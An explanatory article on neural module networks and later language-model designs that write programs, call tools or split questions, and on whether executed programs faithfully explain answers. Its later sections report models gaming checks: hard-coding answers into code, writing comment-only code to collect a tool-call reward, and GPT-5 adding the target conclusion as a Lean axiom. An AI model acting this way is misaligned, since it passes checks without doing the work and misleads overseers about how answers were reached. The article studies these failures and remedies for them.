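# What neural module networks teach about language models that write programs and split up questions

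## What are module networks, and what do today's designs share with them?

A neural module network answers a question by assembling a small program for it and running that program on an image or a text. Each step is a small named neural network, such as `find` or `count`, learned from data. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the design in 2015 for visual question answering, which means answering ordinary-language questions about pictures. Much of its appeal was that a person could read the program and, it seemed, see how the system had reached its answer. Later measurements showed that the program was often a poor guide to what the small networks were doing. Language models now write similar programs, call tools while they reason, or send pieces of a question to separate model calls, and people read these steps with much the same hope of seeing how the model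 reached its answer.

A module is one callable part of a program. In the original systems every module was a learned network, but in newer ones it may be a ready-made model or a few lines of ordinary code. The controller selects which modules, tools or subquestions to use, and in recent designs it is a language model. An intermediate output is what a module, tool or subcall returns before the system forms its final answer.

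### One question, step by step

The idea began when Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) pointed out, in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, that "where is the dog?" shares one piece with "what color is the dog?" and another with "where is the cat?". A system with one part for finding dogs and another for naming places could reuse both parts in other questions.

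Suppose someone asks "How many red cars are there?" about a photograph of a street. A module network has a parser, which is its controller, and an executor, which runs whatever the parser wrote. The parser reads only the question and produces this:

`count(filter[red](find[car]))`

The program runs from the inside out. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, describe a version in which the steps are easy to follow. An object detector first draws boxes around everything in the image that might be an object. `find[car]` gives each box a probability, ideally close to 1 for every car and close to 0 for everything else. `filter[red]` takes that list together with the word "red" and returns a new list, in which only the red cars should keep a high score. `count` turns the list into a number, and the simplest way to do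 that is to add up the scores. With invented figures for four boxes:

| Box | After `find[car]` | After `filter[red]` |
|---|---|---|
| Red car | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Red car, half hidden | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Blue car | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Red fire hydrant | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | | 1.8 |

Training uses the difference between the system's answer, 1.8, and the right answer, 2. If the error is the square of that difference, it is (1.8 − 2)² = 0.04, and its derivative with respect to each of the four filtered scores is 2 × (1.8 − 2) = −0.4. Every operation is smooth, so training can pass the gradient back from `count` to `filter` and then to `find`, adjusting the weights of both.

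But the correction is the same for all four boxes, so it raises the blue car's score as much as the half-hidden red car's. This happens because a wrong total doesn't show which box caused the error. Reusing modules across questions is supposed to solve this problem. `find[car]` also appears in questions about where the car is, and `filter[red]` in questions about red buses, so over many thousands of examples, the weights that work for all those questions should be the ones that make `find[car]` find cars.

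Nothing guarantees that outcome. In their 2015 paper, Andreas and colleagues called the labels on their modules "a notational convenience", since a module labelled "cat" becomes a cat recognizer only if training happens to make it one. If `find[car]` had returned the table's right-hand column by itself, scoring only the red cars highly, and `filter[red]` had passed the list on unchanged, the sum would still be 1.8 and the error would be the same. Outcome-only training, which uses only whether the final answer is right, cannot distinguish these two networks on this question. Subramanian and colleagues show a real case in which a network gave the right answer about a picture of dogs although its `find[dogs]` had missed one of them. The network had combined finding and filtering in a single module.

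The design of `count` matters here too. If it simply sums probabilities, twenty boxes that each have a 5 percent chance of being a car add up to one car, even when the image has none. A more flexible `count` that also receives the boxes' visual features can learn to avoid this error. But Subramanian and colleagues warn that it can also learn to do the work of `find` and `filter` itself, and then the modules below it get little useful correction.

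### How the line developed

The 2015 system ran each question through a ready-made grammatical parser and used fixed rules to turn the result into a layout, so it did not learn its programs. Its modules had other names (`attend` served as `find`, and `measure` did the counting), and they scored positions on a grid laid over the image instead of boxes. The parser handled simple questions but made mistakes on longer ones. For example, "are these people most likely experiencing a work day?" became `be(people, likely)`.

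Alongside the modules, a recurrent network processed the whole question and made its own prediction, which the system combined with the modules' prediction. This network could use grammar that the parser discarded but that affects the answer, such as the difference between "kite" and "kites". It could also capture which answers are more likely when the image is poor. Brown, for example, is a better guess than green for the color of a bear. On a test set of real photographs, the modules alone reached 42.7 percent accuracy, and the combined system reached 54.8 percent. A good part of the performance therefore depended on a prediction that the program does not show.

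The next papers reduced the role of the parser. In *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2016) trained the modules and the choice of layout together, using only questions, answers and the images or databases they referred to. Their system still chose from a handful of layouts that a grammatical parser supplied. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) removed that limit by having a recurrent network write the layout one module at a time.

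A layout is a discrete choice, so no gradient can flow through it as it does through the scores in the table. Hu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning. They sampled layouts, ran them, and made those that led to low error more probable. On CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with long machine-written questions, reinforcement learning from scratch reached 69.0 percent accuracy. Imitating layouts built by hand-written rules reached 78.9 percent, and adding reinforcement learning after imitation raised this to 83.7 percent.

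Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) ran into the same difficulty in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*. They explained that at the start of joint training, the program writer must produce the right program while the functions in it do not yet do anything in particular, and the modules must produce the right answer from programs that may not express the question. They therefore showed the program writer some correct programs first. The system scored 88.6 percent on CLEVR with 9,000 of these programs and 96.9 percent with all 700,000. They also gave every module the same generic architecture, which takes in a block of image features and outputs another of the same shape. This makes modules easy to combine, but it also means that each step outputs a large array of numbers rather than a list of scored boxes that a person could check against the picture.

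The text version came from Gupta, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Module Networks for Reasoning over Text*. Here `find` spreads its scores over the words of a paragraph, `filter` lowers the scores of words that do not fit a condition such as "in the second quarter", and `count` counts the separate stretches of highly scored text. Their training objective shows a weakness that all these systems share. For a question q with correct answer y*, training maximizes

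J = Σ p(y* | z) · p(z | q)

where the sum runs over candidate programs z. The first factor is the chance that program z yields the right answer, and the second is the chance that the parser writes z. Any program that lands on the right answer raises J, whether or not it expresses the question. A program that succeeds on the case at hand by the wrong logic is a spurious program, and Gupta and colleagues describe how one does further damage: the modules in it learn to produce the answer from the wrong steps, and then send misleading feedback to the parser. They eased the problem by supplying approximate programs and intermediate outputs, which they obtained by simple rules, for 5 to 10 percent of the training data.

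### Programs that call ready-made models

A visual program is code that a language model writes to answer a question about an image by calling vision models. The language model can already write code, so there is no need to train a parser, and good vision models remove the need to train a `find` module.

In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) built VisProg, an early system of this kind. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, a few instructions paired with hand-written programs, followed by the new instruction. Without receiving the image, GPT-3 wrote a list of steps, each naming one of 20 modules, its arguments and a variable for the result. An interpreter then ran the steps in order and stored each result under its variable name. Counting the red cars would take two steps, one to locate "red car" in the image and one to count the boxes. No part of the system was trained for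 the task.

In ViperGPT, the system that Surís, Menon and Vondrick, in *ViperGPT*, describe, the controller is Codex, a model for writing code, and the program is unrestricted Python. Codex receives a description of the available functions with their inputs and outputs, much as a programmer would. Behind `find` stands an object detector called GLIP, behind `verify_property` a model that compares images with text, and behind `simple_query` BLIP-2, a general model for questions about images. A program in this style for the red cars might read:

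```
cars = image_patch.find("car")
red = [c for c in cars if c.verify_property("car", "red")]
return str(len(red))
```

This is very nearly `count(filter[red](find[car]))` again, with two differences. The steps now pass hard values, so a doubtful car is either in the list or out of it, whereas the module network would have carried its 0.7 forward. Corrections also no longer run backward from `verify_property` to `find`, so the later step cannot shift `find` toward red cars. Surís and colleagues present this separation as a solution to problems in the older systems, arguing that learning everything together made training hard and left modules that did not do their intended jobs.

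The language model can write valid programs that differ a lot in how much of the work a reader can inspect. It could also write `find("red car")`, which leaves the judgment of color to the detector, or `simple_query("How many red cars are there?")`, which leaves everything to BLIP-2 in one step.

Ge, Subramanian and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Visual Programming*, added one function, `recursive_query`, to ViperGPT's list. When the running program calls it, the language model writes new code to answer the subquestion. That code may contain further recursive queries, down to a maximum depth of ten. The subquestion states the type of value to return, as in "Return a bool, is there a black cat in the picture?". Without that statement, the pieces of code were sometimes incompatible because one expected true or false and another returned a word. The gains over their own rerun of ViperGPT were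 modest, for instance 45.6 against 44.6 percent on GQA, a standard set of multi-step questions about photographs.

Some of the same people worked on both module networks and today's designs. Sanjay Subramanian was first author of the 2020 study of faithfulness in module networks and second author of the paper on recursive visual programs. Trevor Darrell co-authored the original 2015 paper and the recursive one. Ge and colleagues write that module networks proved hard to train on real-world data, particularly when the individual module outputs were meant to be interpretable.

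### Models that look for themselves

In a tool-calling model, by contrast, the controller receives the image as well as the question. An open example is DeepEyes (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which has 7 billion parameters. After each stretch of written reasoning, the model either answers or gives the coordinates of a region. If it gives coordinates, the system adds an enlarged crop of that region to the model's context, and the model continues reasoning. Asked about the red cars, the model might zoom in on the far end of the street, where the cars are small, and then reply "three", or it might reply "three" straight away. The counting happens somewhere inside the network, not in a separate `count` module.

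Training rewards the whole sequence of steps:

R = R_acc + R_format + 1[R_acc > 0] · R_tool

The three terms reward a correct answer, a well-formed output, and the use of at least one crop, though the last applies only if the answer is also correct. Zheng and colleagues added the crop bonus because the model in early attempts seldom zoomed in, and often chose poor regions when it did. The bonus applies whether or not the crop helped produce the answer. Zheng and colleagues also consider training everything together an advantage over systems with separately built parts. Joint training, which ViperGPT's designers blamed for the failures of module networks, has therefore returned within a single large model.

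Commercial systems took the same route. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) announced that its models o3 and o4-mini, since retired, could crop, zoom and rotate pictures while reasoning, without separate specialized models. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, describes a Google model that writes Python to crop or mark up an image and then receives the altered image in its context. In one example, the model draws a numbered box over each finger on a hand to count them. The boxes bring back something like the output of `find` that anyone can check, though the model still has access to the original picture when it reads off the final number.

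### Subquestions in separate calls

The last design divides the question instead of the image processing. In factored decomposition, a language model acting as controller writes subquestions, separate calls answer them without seeing one another's context, and a final call combines the answers. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* on multiple-choice questions in text, so the street photograph has to become a written list of parked vehicles. The controller might first ask which entries are cars. It can then copy the answer into a second subquestion, asking which of these are red, and the call that answers it never sees the original question. The controller keeps revising its list of open subquestions until it signals that it has enough answers. The final call receives the original question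 along with all the subquestions and answers, so it can still answer without using them, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge. They used only prompting and did not train the model for the procedure.

Their aim was reasoning that people can trust. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) instead uses separate calls to handle inputs too long for a model to read at once. If the vehicle list ran to a million lines, the system would store it as a variable in a Python session and give the controller little more than its length and opening. The controller would write a loop that cuts the list into slices, uses a sub-model to count the red cars in each, and adds the counts in ordinary code. The controller receives printed results only in shortened form. On a task that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long text, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone and 58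 as the controller, with a smaller model answering the subcalls. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter form, in which the running model reads only the context of its current subproblem and returns only the answer.

In the table below, "input" means the image or document, as distinct from the question about it.

| Design | Who writes the program? | Does training adjust the parts together? | What passes between parts? | Does the controller see the input? | Training signal |
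|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural module network | A grammatical parser at first, later a learned network | Yes | Soft scores over image regions or words, or blocks of image features | No, only the question | The final answer, often with some example programs |
| Visual program (VisProg, ViperGPT, recursive visual programming) | A language model, from examples or a description of the functions | No | Definite values: boxes, image patches, words, numbers | No, only the question | None for the task |
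| Tool-calling model (DeepEyes) | The model itself, one step at a time | Yes, within one large model | Text and crops, all in one growing context | Yes | The final answer and its format, plus a bonus for a correct answer that used a crop |
| Separate subcalls | A language model, as subquestions or as code that makes the calls | No | Written answers, and stored variables where the controller writes code | In factored decomposition, yes; in the system of Zhang and colleagues, only fragments | None for the task when prompted; one small version learned from recorded runs of a larger model |

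## What does running a program guarantee about the answer?

When code produces the answer, the relation is short enough to write down:

y = run(p, x)

The controller writes a program from the question. The program and the values its modules return then determine the answer, unless the code draws random numbers. If the last line is `return str(len(red))` and `red` holds two boxes, the answer is 2. In ordinary written reasoning, the steps don't determine the answer. A language model can write "3 + 2 = 5" and then answer 6, because it generates the answer as more text after the reasoning.

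Execution secures that much and no more. Before p explains why the system answered q with y, three further conditions must hold:

1. p expresses q.
2. Each module computes what its name says.
3. Nothing that settles the answer reaches it outside the stated steps.

### How each condition can fail behind a right answer

The street photograph from earlier shows two red cars (one of them half hidden), a blue car and a red fire hydrant. The right answer to "How many red cars are there?" is 2. If the blue car were removed, a program that counts all the cars without checking their color would also return 2, though it answers a different question.

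The same thing happens in a program that Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *Once Upon an Input*, print as a success of their method. The question is how many large things in a CLEVR scene are in front of the cyan object and behind the brown ball. A language model first listed the objects with x and y coordinates, then wrote code that compares only the x values, which give the horizontal position. The code finds one large thing between the two, a yellow cube, and 1 is the right answer. Comparing the y values instead, taking a larger y as nearer the viewer, would also give 1, but it would count a green cube.

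Modules can make mistakes even when the program is correct. Suppose the blue car is back in the image, and the program correctly finds cars and keeps the red ones. If `find("car")` misses the half-hidden car and mistakes the hydrant for a car, the color test keeps one red car and the hydrant, and the count is 2.

The clearest case of outside information is the program `return "2"`, written by a model that has already looked at the picture and counted. The formula still holds, since 2 follows from p. But such a program exists for every possible answer, right or wrong, so getting an answer from an interpreter is no evidence that the interpreter computed it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a similar standard for written reasoning: an explanation is faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. Running a program makes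 the answer depend on the code, but doesn't ensure that the code contains all of those factors.

### What the text-only designs showed

The claim that execution brings faithfulness is strongest for programs that work on text alone. Their modules are mostly Python's own operations, and Python's `sum` does add things up, so these programs meet the condition about modules almost automatically. The other two conditions still have to be met.

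*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), short for program-aided language models, gave Codex a few worked problems with the reasoning written as Python and the final answers left out. Codex then wrote a program for each new problem, and an interpreter ran it. This solved 72.0 percent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, against 65.6 percent when Codex reasoned in sentences before answering, a method known as chain-of-thought prompting. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell to 23.1 percent with reasoning in sentences, but only to 61.2 percent with programs. In 16 of 25 cases they inspected, the sentences were nearly the same for small and large numbers, so the failures were mostly in the arithmetic.

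The large-number test also gives some indirect evidence that most of the programs with correct answers computed them, because Codex could seldom have worked out those answers in advance. This evidence gets weaker as models get better at solving problems before they write any code.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) had much the same idea in the same month, in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They pointed out that a model that gets each addition right 90 percent of the time has a less than 1 percent chance of getting 50 right, whereas a Python loop can do them all in a few lines. With Codex, writing programs scored an average of 68.9 percent over seven datasets, compared with 56.7 percent for chain-of-thought prompting. The gap was widest on questions about financial reports, where the numbers are often in the millions.

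Both papers make fairly modest claims about accuracy. Gao and colleagues say that the interpreter will perform any complex computation accurately "given the correctly generated program". But the language model may do part of the reasoning while writing the program. One of their examples lists some furniture and fridges mixed in with two potatoes, two onions, a cabbage, a lettuce and a cauliflower, and asks for the number of vegetables. The code contains a dictionary of the five kinds of vegetable and their quantities, and adds the quantities to get 7. The language model sorted the vegetables from the other items when it wrote the dictionary. The program shows the addition but not the reason for the selection, though here a reader can check the selection against the question in a few seconds.

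*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) made the stronger claim, calling its method "faithful-by-construction" in an early version. A language model translates the question into a chain of reasoning that includes a program, and a deterministic solver runs the program to get the answer. The method was also more accurate than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on 9 of 10 benchmarks.

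The guarantee covers only the step from program to answer. How the model got from the question to the program remains opaque, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system for logic problems, guarantees faithfulness only "as long as the problem formulation is correct", which is a demanding condition. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) measures the gap in planning problems as the share of outputs that a solver can solve minus the share that also keep the meaning of the task. When a Qwen model used the solver's error messages to repair its outputs, the solver accepted more of them, but the share that kept the meaning remained much lower.

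### Programs that already contain the answer

In a text-only design, the model usually reads all the data before it writes the program. The program then takes no input, because its source code already contains everything it needs. So the model may solve the problem first and then write a program that prints the solution.

Chen and colleagues found that, without examples to imitate, the model sometimes reasoned in comments, which the interpreter skips, instead of in code. When they made the model slightly less likely to produce the `#` character, which starts a comment in Python, accuracy improved greatly. *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner* (2025) reports that language models asked for robot-planning code often wrote code that only printed a finished plan. Training can make this problem worse. In a *CodeDance* (2025) experiment, rewarding every successful tool call led a model to write code made up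 entirely of comments, which runs without error and does nothing.

Stein and colleagues measured how common such programs are. They used Program of Thoughts prompting with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 benchmarks, and had a language model pick out the problems that a real program could solve. On tasks where most problems were judged solvable this way, over half of the programs returned a hard-coded answer. For the CLEVR question about the cyan object, the program set two counts to zero, worked through the scene in comments, reset the counts to 2 and 1, and returned 3.

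Accuracy scores barely show whether a program computed its answer or had it hard-coded, because a hard-coded answer is as good as the model's own reasoning, which is often right. When the method of Stein and colleagues, which sends a faulty program back for revision, replaced 1,138 hard-coded programs with ones that computed something, accuracy on those problems rose by only 5.2 percentage points. Fixing syntax errors raised accuracy by 20 points. With o4-mini on a task about family relations, 80 percent of the answers were right, although only about 1 percent of the programs did any real computing.

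The most detailed study is by Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*. They took three models that write out long reasoning before the program (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B) and gave them scheduling problems, logic grids and block-stacking puzzles. The instructions told the models to let the program do the solving. In 77 percent of 2,000 cases, the reasoning nevertheless reached a complete answer before the program existed. Amonkar and colleagues then had another language model compare each program that ran with the reasoning before it:

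| What the program took from the earlier reasoning | Programs | Programs that were right when the earlier answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer, printed without computing it | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Some decisions, written into the code | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| A search order or tiebreak that leads to the earlier answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Nothing | 1,628 | 32 percent of 84 |

The last column covers only cases where Amonkar and colleagues could check the earlier answer, so some of its numbers are tiny. The first and last rows still differ as one would expect, because a program can correct a mistake in the reasoning only if it computes the answer afresh instead of copying it. When the earlier answer was right, all 26 hard-coded programs passed the usual test, which checks only the output.

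Stein and colleagues found hard-coding in over half of their programs, while Amonkar and colleagues found it in under 3 percent. The models, tasks and instructions all differed, and neither study isolates the cause. The rate also varied widely within the second study, where 40 of the 47 hard-coded programs came from GPT-OSS writing plain Python for one dataset, which involves planning a day of meetings in different places. The labels also depend on a language model's judgment, which Amonkar and colleagues checked against only 60 reference labels, though it agreed with 57 of them. These results don't establish a general rate, so anyone who relies on a particular system would have to measure the rate for that system.

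The programs in the last row also call for some caution. Of the 84 that took nothing from a wrong earlier answer, 37 still printed that same wrong answer. The same model writes the reasoning and the code, one after the other, so a misreading of the problem can affect both. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two people who worked separately.

### When a reader can see the fault

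A program that only returns a constant is at least easy to spot. Anyone who opens it and finds `return "2"` can see that it doesn't explain the answer, whereas written reasoning may look normal even when it leaves out what settled the answer. Software can use this advantage too. *CodeSteer* (2025) describes a checker that scores code for signs of search, symbolic work and numerical work, and attaches a warning when the score is low so that the model can try again.

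The advantage depends on a person or a checker reading the code, which doesn't happen in an evaluation that compares only outputs. Reading the code gives a reason to distrust the program, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at 2.

An answer that is only partly written into the code is also harder to spot. Programs for word problems contain many legitimate constants copied from the question, and the reader has to tell these from values the model worked out itself. A program that tries people in a certain order looks like a real search even if the model chose the order because it had already found the solution. Amonkar and colleagues tested two prompt warnings against solving the problem in advance, which forbade only obvious hard-coding. The number of hard-coded meeting programs from GPT-OSS fell from 40 to 0 and 1, but the number with some decisions written in rose from 11 to 15 under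 one warning and fell to 7 under the other.

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate logic problems from English into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and then prove or refute the conclusion. When the models did both jobs in one pass, the researchers found little evidence that they distorted the translation to make a proof work. When the jobs were separate and the second prompt told the model not to change the translation, GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In more than half of those runs, the added axiom was the conclusion it was supposed to prove, which is the logical equivalent of `return "2"`. An automatic comparison of the two stages exposes the added axioms.

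DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever did this. Its errors were in the translation. One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule that links the place to the event. DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula, so the proof was trivial, and its answer, "true", was correct. The language model that Kim and colleagues used as a judge did not detect the error. Someone who read only the Lean code would see that the premise and conclusion match, which is suspicious but possible, and would need the English to know that anything was wrong.

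Withholding the values from the model is a surer remedy for hard-coding. Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and places in two kinds of scheduling problem with placeholders such as `Person1` and `T1`, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. A model that never receives the values cannot print an answer that depends on them. The change cut the amount of text devoted to solving the problem in advance by 97 percent without reducing accuracy. For GPT-OSS on the meeting problems in Python, accuracy rose from 66 to 82 percent. The method works only where the values separate cleanly from the structure of the problem, as they do in a timetable or a question about a photograph. VisProg and ViperGPT have had this protection from the start, because their controllers write the program without receiving the image. Such a controller can still write a guess into the code, but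 the program can get information about the picture only from its modules.

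## What was found when the outputs of modules were measured?

When a program gets all its information about a picture from its modules, it matters a great deal whether modules such as `find` and `filter` do what their names describe. For several years researchers judged this from a handful of printed examples. In 2020 Subramanian and colleagues measured it by comparing the modules' outputs in trained networks with human annotations of what each module should return. They used the term "module-wise faithfulness" for how closely each module's output matches the output its name implies.

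### Marking the right outputs

The measurements used two datasets. In NLVR2, the system receives two photographs and a sentence such as "All the dogs are black", and must decide whether the sentence is true. DROP asks questions about a paragraph, often a football report or a passage of history, and most answers require counting, sorting or comparing.

The image network had no parser. The researchers gave it a correct program for every sentence and specified which words each module should attend to. They generated these programs automatically from question breakdowns written by crowd workers, 26,311 for training and 5,772 for development. Errors in the programs therefore can't explain much of what went wrong, although some of the generated programs were needlessly complicated. The text network had to learn its own parser, and one version was given rule-generated programs for 4,000 training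 questions to learn from. When the researchers scored its modules, though, they supplied correct programs, so that parsing mistakes wouldn't lower the scores.

Experts drew the correct boxes for every `find`, `filter`, `with-relation` and `relocate` step in 536 NLVR2 examples. For 215 DROP questions, annotators marked the stretches of the paragraph that each module should pick out.

On images, a detector proposes 36 boxes per picture. A module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5, and a selected box matches a marked one if their overlap is more than half of the area they cover together. The score is then the usual F1:

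precision = selected boxes that match a marked box / all selected boxes

recall = marked boxes that a selected box matches / all marked boxes

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The researchers computed this for each example and averaged. A perfect module would reach only 0.89, because the detector sometimes proposes no suitable box.

In the street photograph from earlier, `find[car]` should return three cars. If it returns only the two red ones, its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 and its F1 is 0.8. If `filter[red]` then passes that list on unchanged, its F1 is 1 even though it filtered nothing, because its output is exactly the two red cars. The measure only compares outputs, so finding out which module selected the red cars requires looking at the whole chain.

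On text, a module spreads probability over the words of the paragraph, and the score is close to an ordinary cross-entropy loss:

I = − Σᵢ log( Σⱼ pⱼ )

The inner sum adds up the probability on all words j of one marked stretch, and the outer sum runs over the marked stretches i. A lower score is better. If a paragraph mentions three field goals and `find[field goal]` puts a third of its probability on each, the score is 3 × ln 3, or about 3.3, which is the best possible with three stretches. If it puts 98 percent on the longest and 1 percent on each of the others, the score is about 9.2. The scores can rank networks on the same questions, but they have no fixed scale, because there is no upper limit and the best possible value rises with the number of marked stretches.

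### Good answers from bad modules

The image network sat on top of LXMERT, a pretrained model that processes a sentence and the detector's boxes together. LXMERT alone, with no modules, answered 71.7 percent of the examples correctly. The modular versions differed in how `count` worked and in two remedies explained further below:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | F1, all modules | F1, `find` | F1, `filter` |
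|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible `count` that also receives visual features | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| `count` that adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| `count` that also discounts overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| The same, with each module's words isolated | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| The same, with `find` and `filter` trained in advance | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
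| The same, with both remedies | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The modular network that answered most accurately had the least accurate modules. With all the examples pooled, only 6.9 percent of the boxes its modules selected matched a marked box. In one example, its `find` module gave most of the boxes meaningless probabilities, but `count` still returned the right number, three.

Together, the two remedies lowered accuracy by 2.5 points compared with that network and raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.47. That is a large improvement, but 0.47 is still only about half of the 0.89 ceiling. The quality of `find` also varied greatly by object. Its score averaged 0.71 for dogs, which are common in NLVR2, but 0.29 for barbells and 0.05 for safety pins.

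Subramanian and colleagues recomputed these numbers in three other ways, for example by pooling all the boxes instead of averaging over examples. The F1 of the flexible-`count` network then ranged from 0.11 to 0.39, and that of the network with both remedies from 0.38 to 0.62. The first was the worst and the second the best under every method, while some of the networks in between changed places. The ranking of the worst and best networks is therefore reliable, but a statement like "the modules are 47 percent faithful" would not be, because the F1 depends on how it is computed.

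In the text results below, "answer F1" is DROP's measure of how well the final answer matches the right one, and it does not involve boxes.

| Version | Answer F1 | Cross-entropy, all modules (lower is better) | Cross-entropy, `find` |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example programs, with a catch-all answer module | 63.5 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| No example programs, without the catch-all module | 60.8 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
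| Example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 | 13.7 |
| Example programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 |
| Example programs and supervised module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 | 7.6 |

Supervising module outputs lowered cross-entropy from 11.2 to 6.5 without reducing performance. The supervision covered only `find-num` and `find-date`, which look up the number or date attached to an event, and its rough labels came from simple rules. For a question about the longest touchdown, the rule assumed that the number nearest each mention of "touchdown" belonged to it. `find` also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6, although it had no labels of its own. One would hope for this, since `find-num` can return the numbers of all the touchdowns only if `find` has passed it all the touchdowns.

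The network given example programs and no other help has the worst cross-entropy in the table, so teaching modules to name programs correctly evidently doesn't ensure that the modules will run those programs correctly.

### Four ways for a module to stop matching its name

Subramanian and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the design of the networks. Training on final answers can't correct them as long as the answers are right.

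The first cause is a later module with too much capacity. The flexible `count` multiplies each box's probability by the box's visual features, adds up the results, and passes the sum through further trainable layers that output a number. The features come from LXMERT, which has already processed the boxes along with the sentence. Even if the probabilities from `find` are close to random, the weighted sum still holds a lot of information about the scene, and the layers inside `count` can learn to predict the number from it. Training can then reduce the error without improving `find`. If `count` can only add up probabilities, training can correct a wrong total only by changing those probabilities, so it has to adjust `find` and `filter`. The version that discounts overlapping boxes is a compromise, with fewer than 300 trainable parameters and no access to visual features. Replacing the flexible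 `count` with either of the simpler ones raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.28.

The second cause is leakage, which is harder to see in a diagram of the network. In `filter[red](find[car])`, the `find` module receives only the word "car", but as a vector that a language encoder computed from the whole sentence. That vector may already express that the car is red, in which case the word "red" has reached `find` by a path that the program doesn't show. `find` can then return only the red cars, leaving `filter[red]` with nothing to remove.

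In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) measured how much of this information there is. They took five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", computed a vector for each word with BERT, ELMo or GPT (three language encoders), and trained a small classifier to guess a property of one word from the vector of another. From GPT's vector for the verb, the classifier could tell almost perfectly whether the subject was singular or plural. As a control, they used older word vectors that ignore context, and the classifier did no better than chance. It was less accurate on the subject's gender, which it guessed correctly only about 75 percent of the time from BERT's vectors for the other words.

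Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a much more general result for decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT and most later language models. With probability one, two different prompts never give such a model the same internal state at the last word, even after ordinary training, so that state identifies the entire prompt. The theorem doesn't cover BERT or LXMERT, which have a different design. It also shows only that the state contains the information, which a given module may be unable to use.

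There is some evidence that modules use words they aren't supposed to attend to. In an NLVR2 example about llamas eating, Subramanian and colleagues found that `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas, presumably because it was selecting only llamas that were eating, and these weren't. They then blanked out all the words a module wasn't supposed to attend to and ran LXMERT on what remained. With "eating" gone, `find` selected the llamas. Across the dataset, blanking out words this way raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.33, but accuracy fell from 69.6 to 67.3 percent, since context helps a model understand words.

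The third cause is a module general enough to answer questions by itself. For DROP, the researchers added `extract-answer`, which predicts the answer directly from the encoded paragraph, for questions that the other modules couldn't express. When the parser picks it, there are no intermediate steps to look at. This also harms interpretability on other questions, because the more specific modules get no training on that example and the encoder learns to do the reasoning internally, where nobody can inspect it. Gupta and colleagues had warned in 2019 that such a shortcut would make a network worse at using its interpretable modules, even where those would be enough. Removing `extract-answer` improved cross-entropy from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered answer F1 from 63.5 to 60.8.

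When a module is missing, the others end up doing its work. "How long was the longest touchdown?" needs a program that finds the touchdowns and then takes the longest. Without `find-max-num`, the program is just `find[touchdown]`, which gives the right answer only if `find` returns the longest touchdown alone. Gupta and colleagues described the same effect when they considered training on questions their modules couldn't express. They said the modules in the program adapt to produce the answer anyway and get worse at their own tasks.

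The measured support for this last cause is weaker than it looks. Subramanian and colleagues write that faithfulness "deteriorates significantly to 8.4" without the sorting and comparison modules. Lower scores are better, and among the networks trained with example programs, the one with supervised module outputs scored 6.5 and the one without that supervision scored 11.2. They don't specify which kind of training the 8.4 network had, so removing the modules made faithfulness worse if its outputs were supervised, but faithfulness improved after the removal if they weren't. The mechanism is plausible, and they also print a case in which `find[touchdown run]` missed one of the runs, but the 8.4 score isn't enough to confirm it.

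Having the right module available isn't always enough, either. *Paired Examples as Indirect Supervision in Latent Decision Models* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that did have `find-max-num`. On questions about the longest field goal, its `find` selected only the longest one, so `find-max-num` received a list with a single entry. The vector for "field goal" came from a question that also contained "longest", and this leakage had the same effect as a missing module.

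### When the wrong `find` gives itself away

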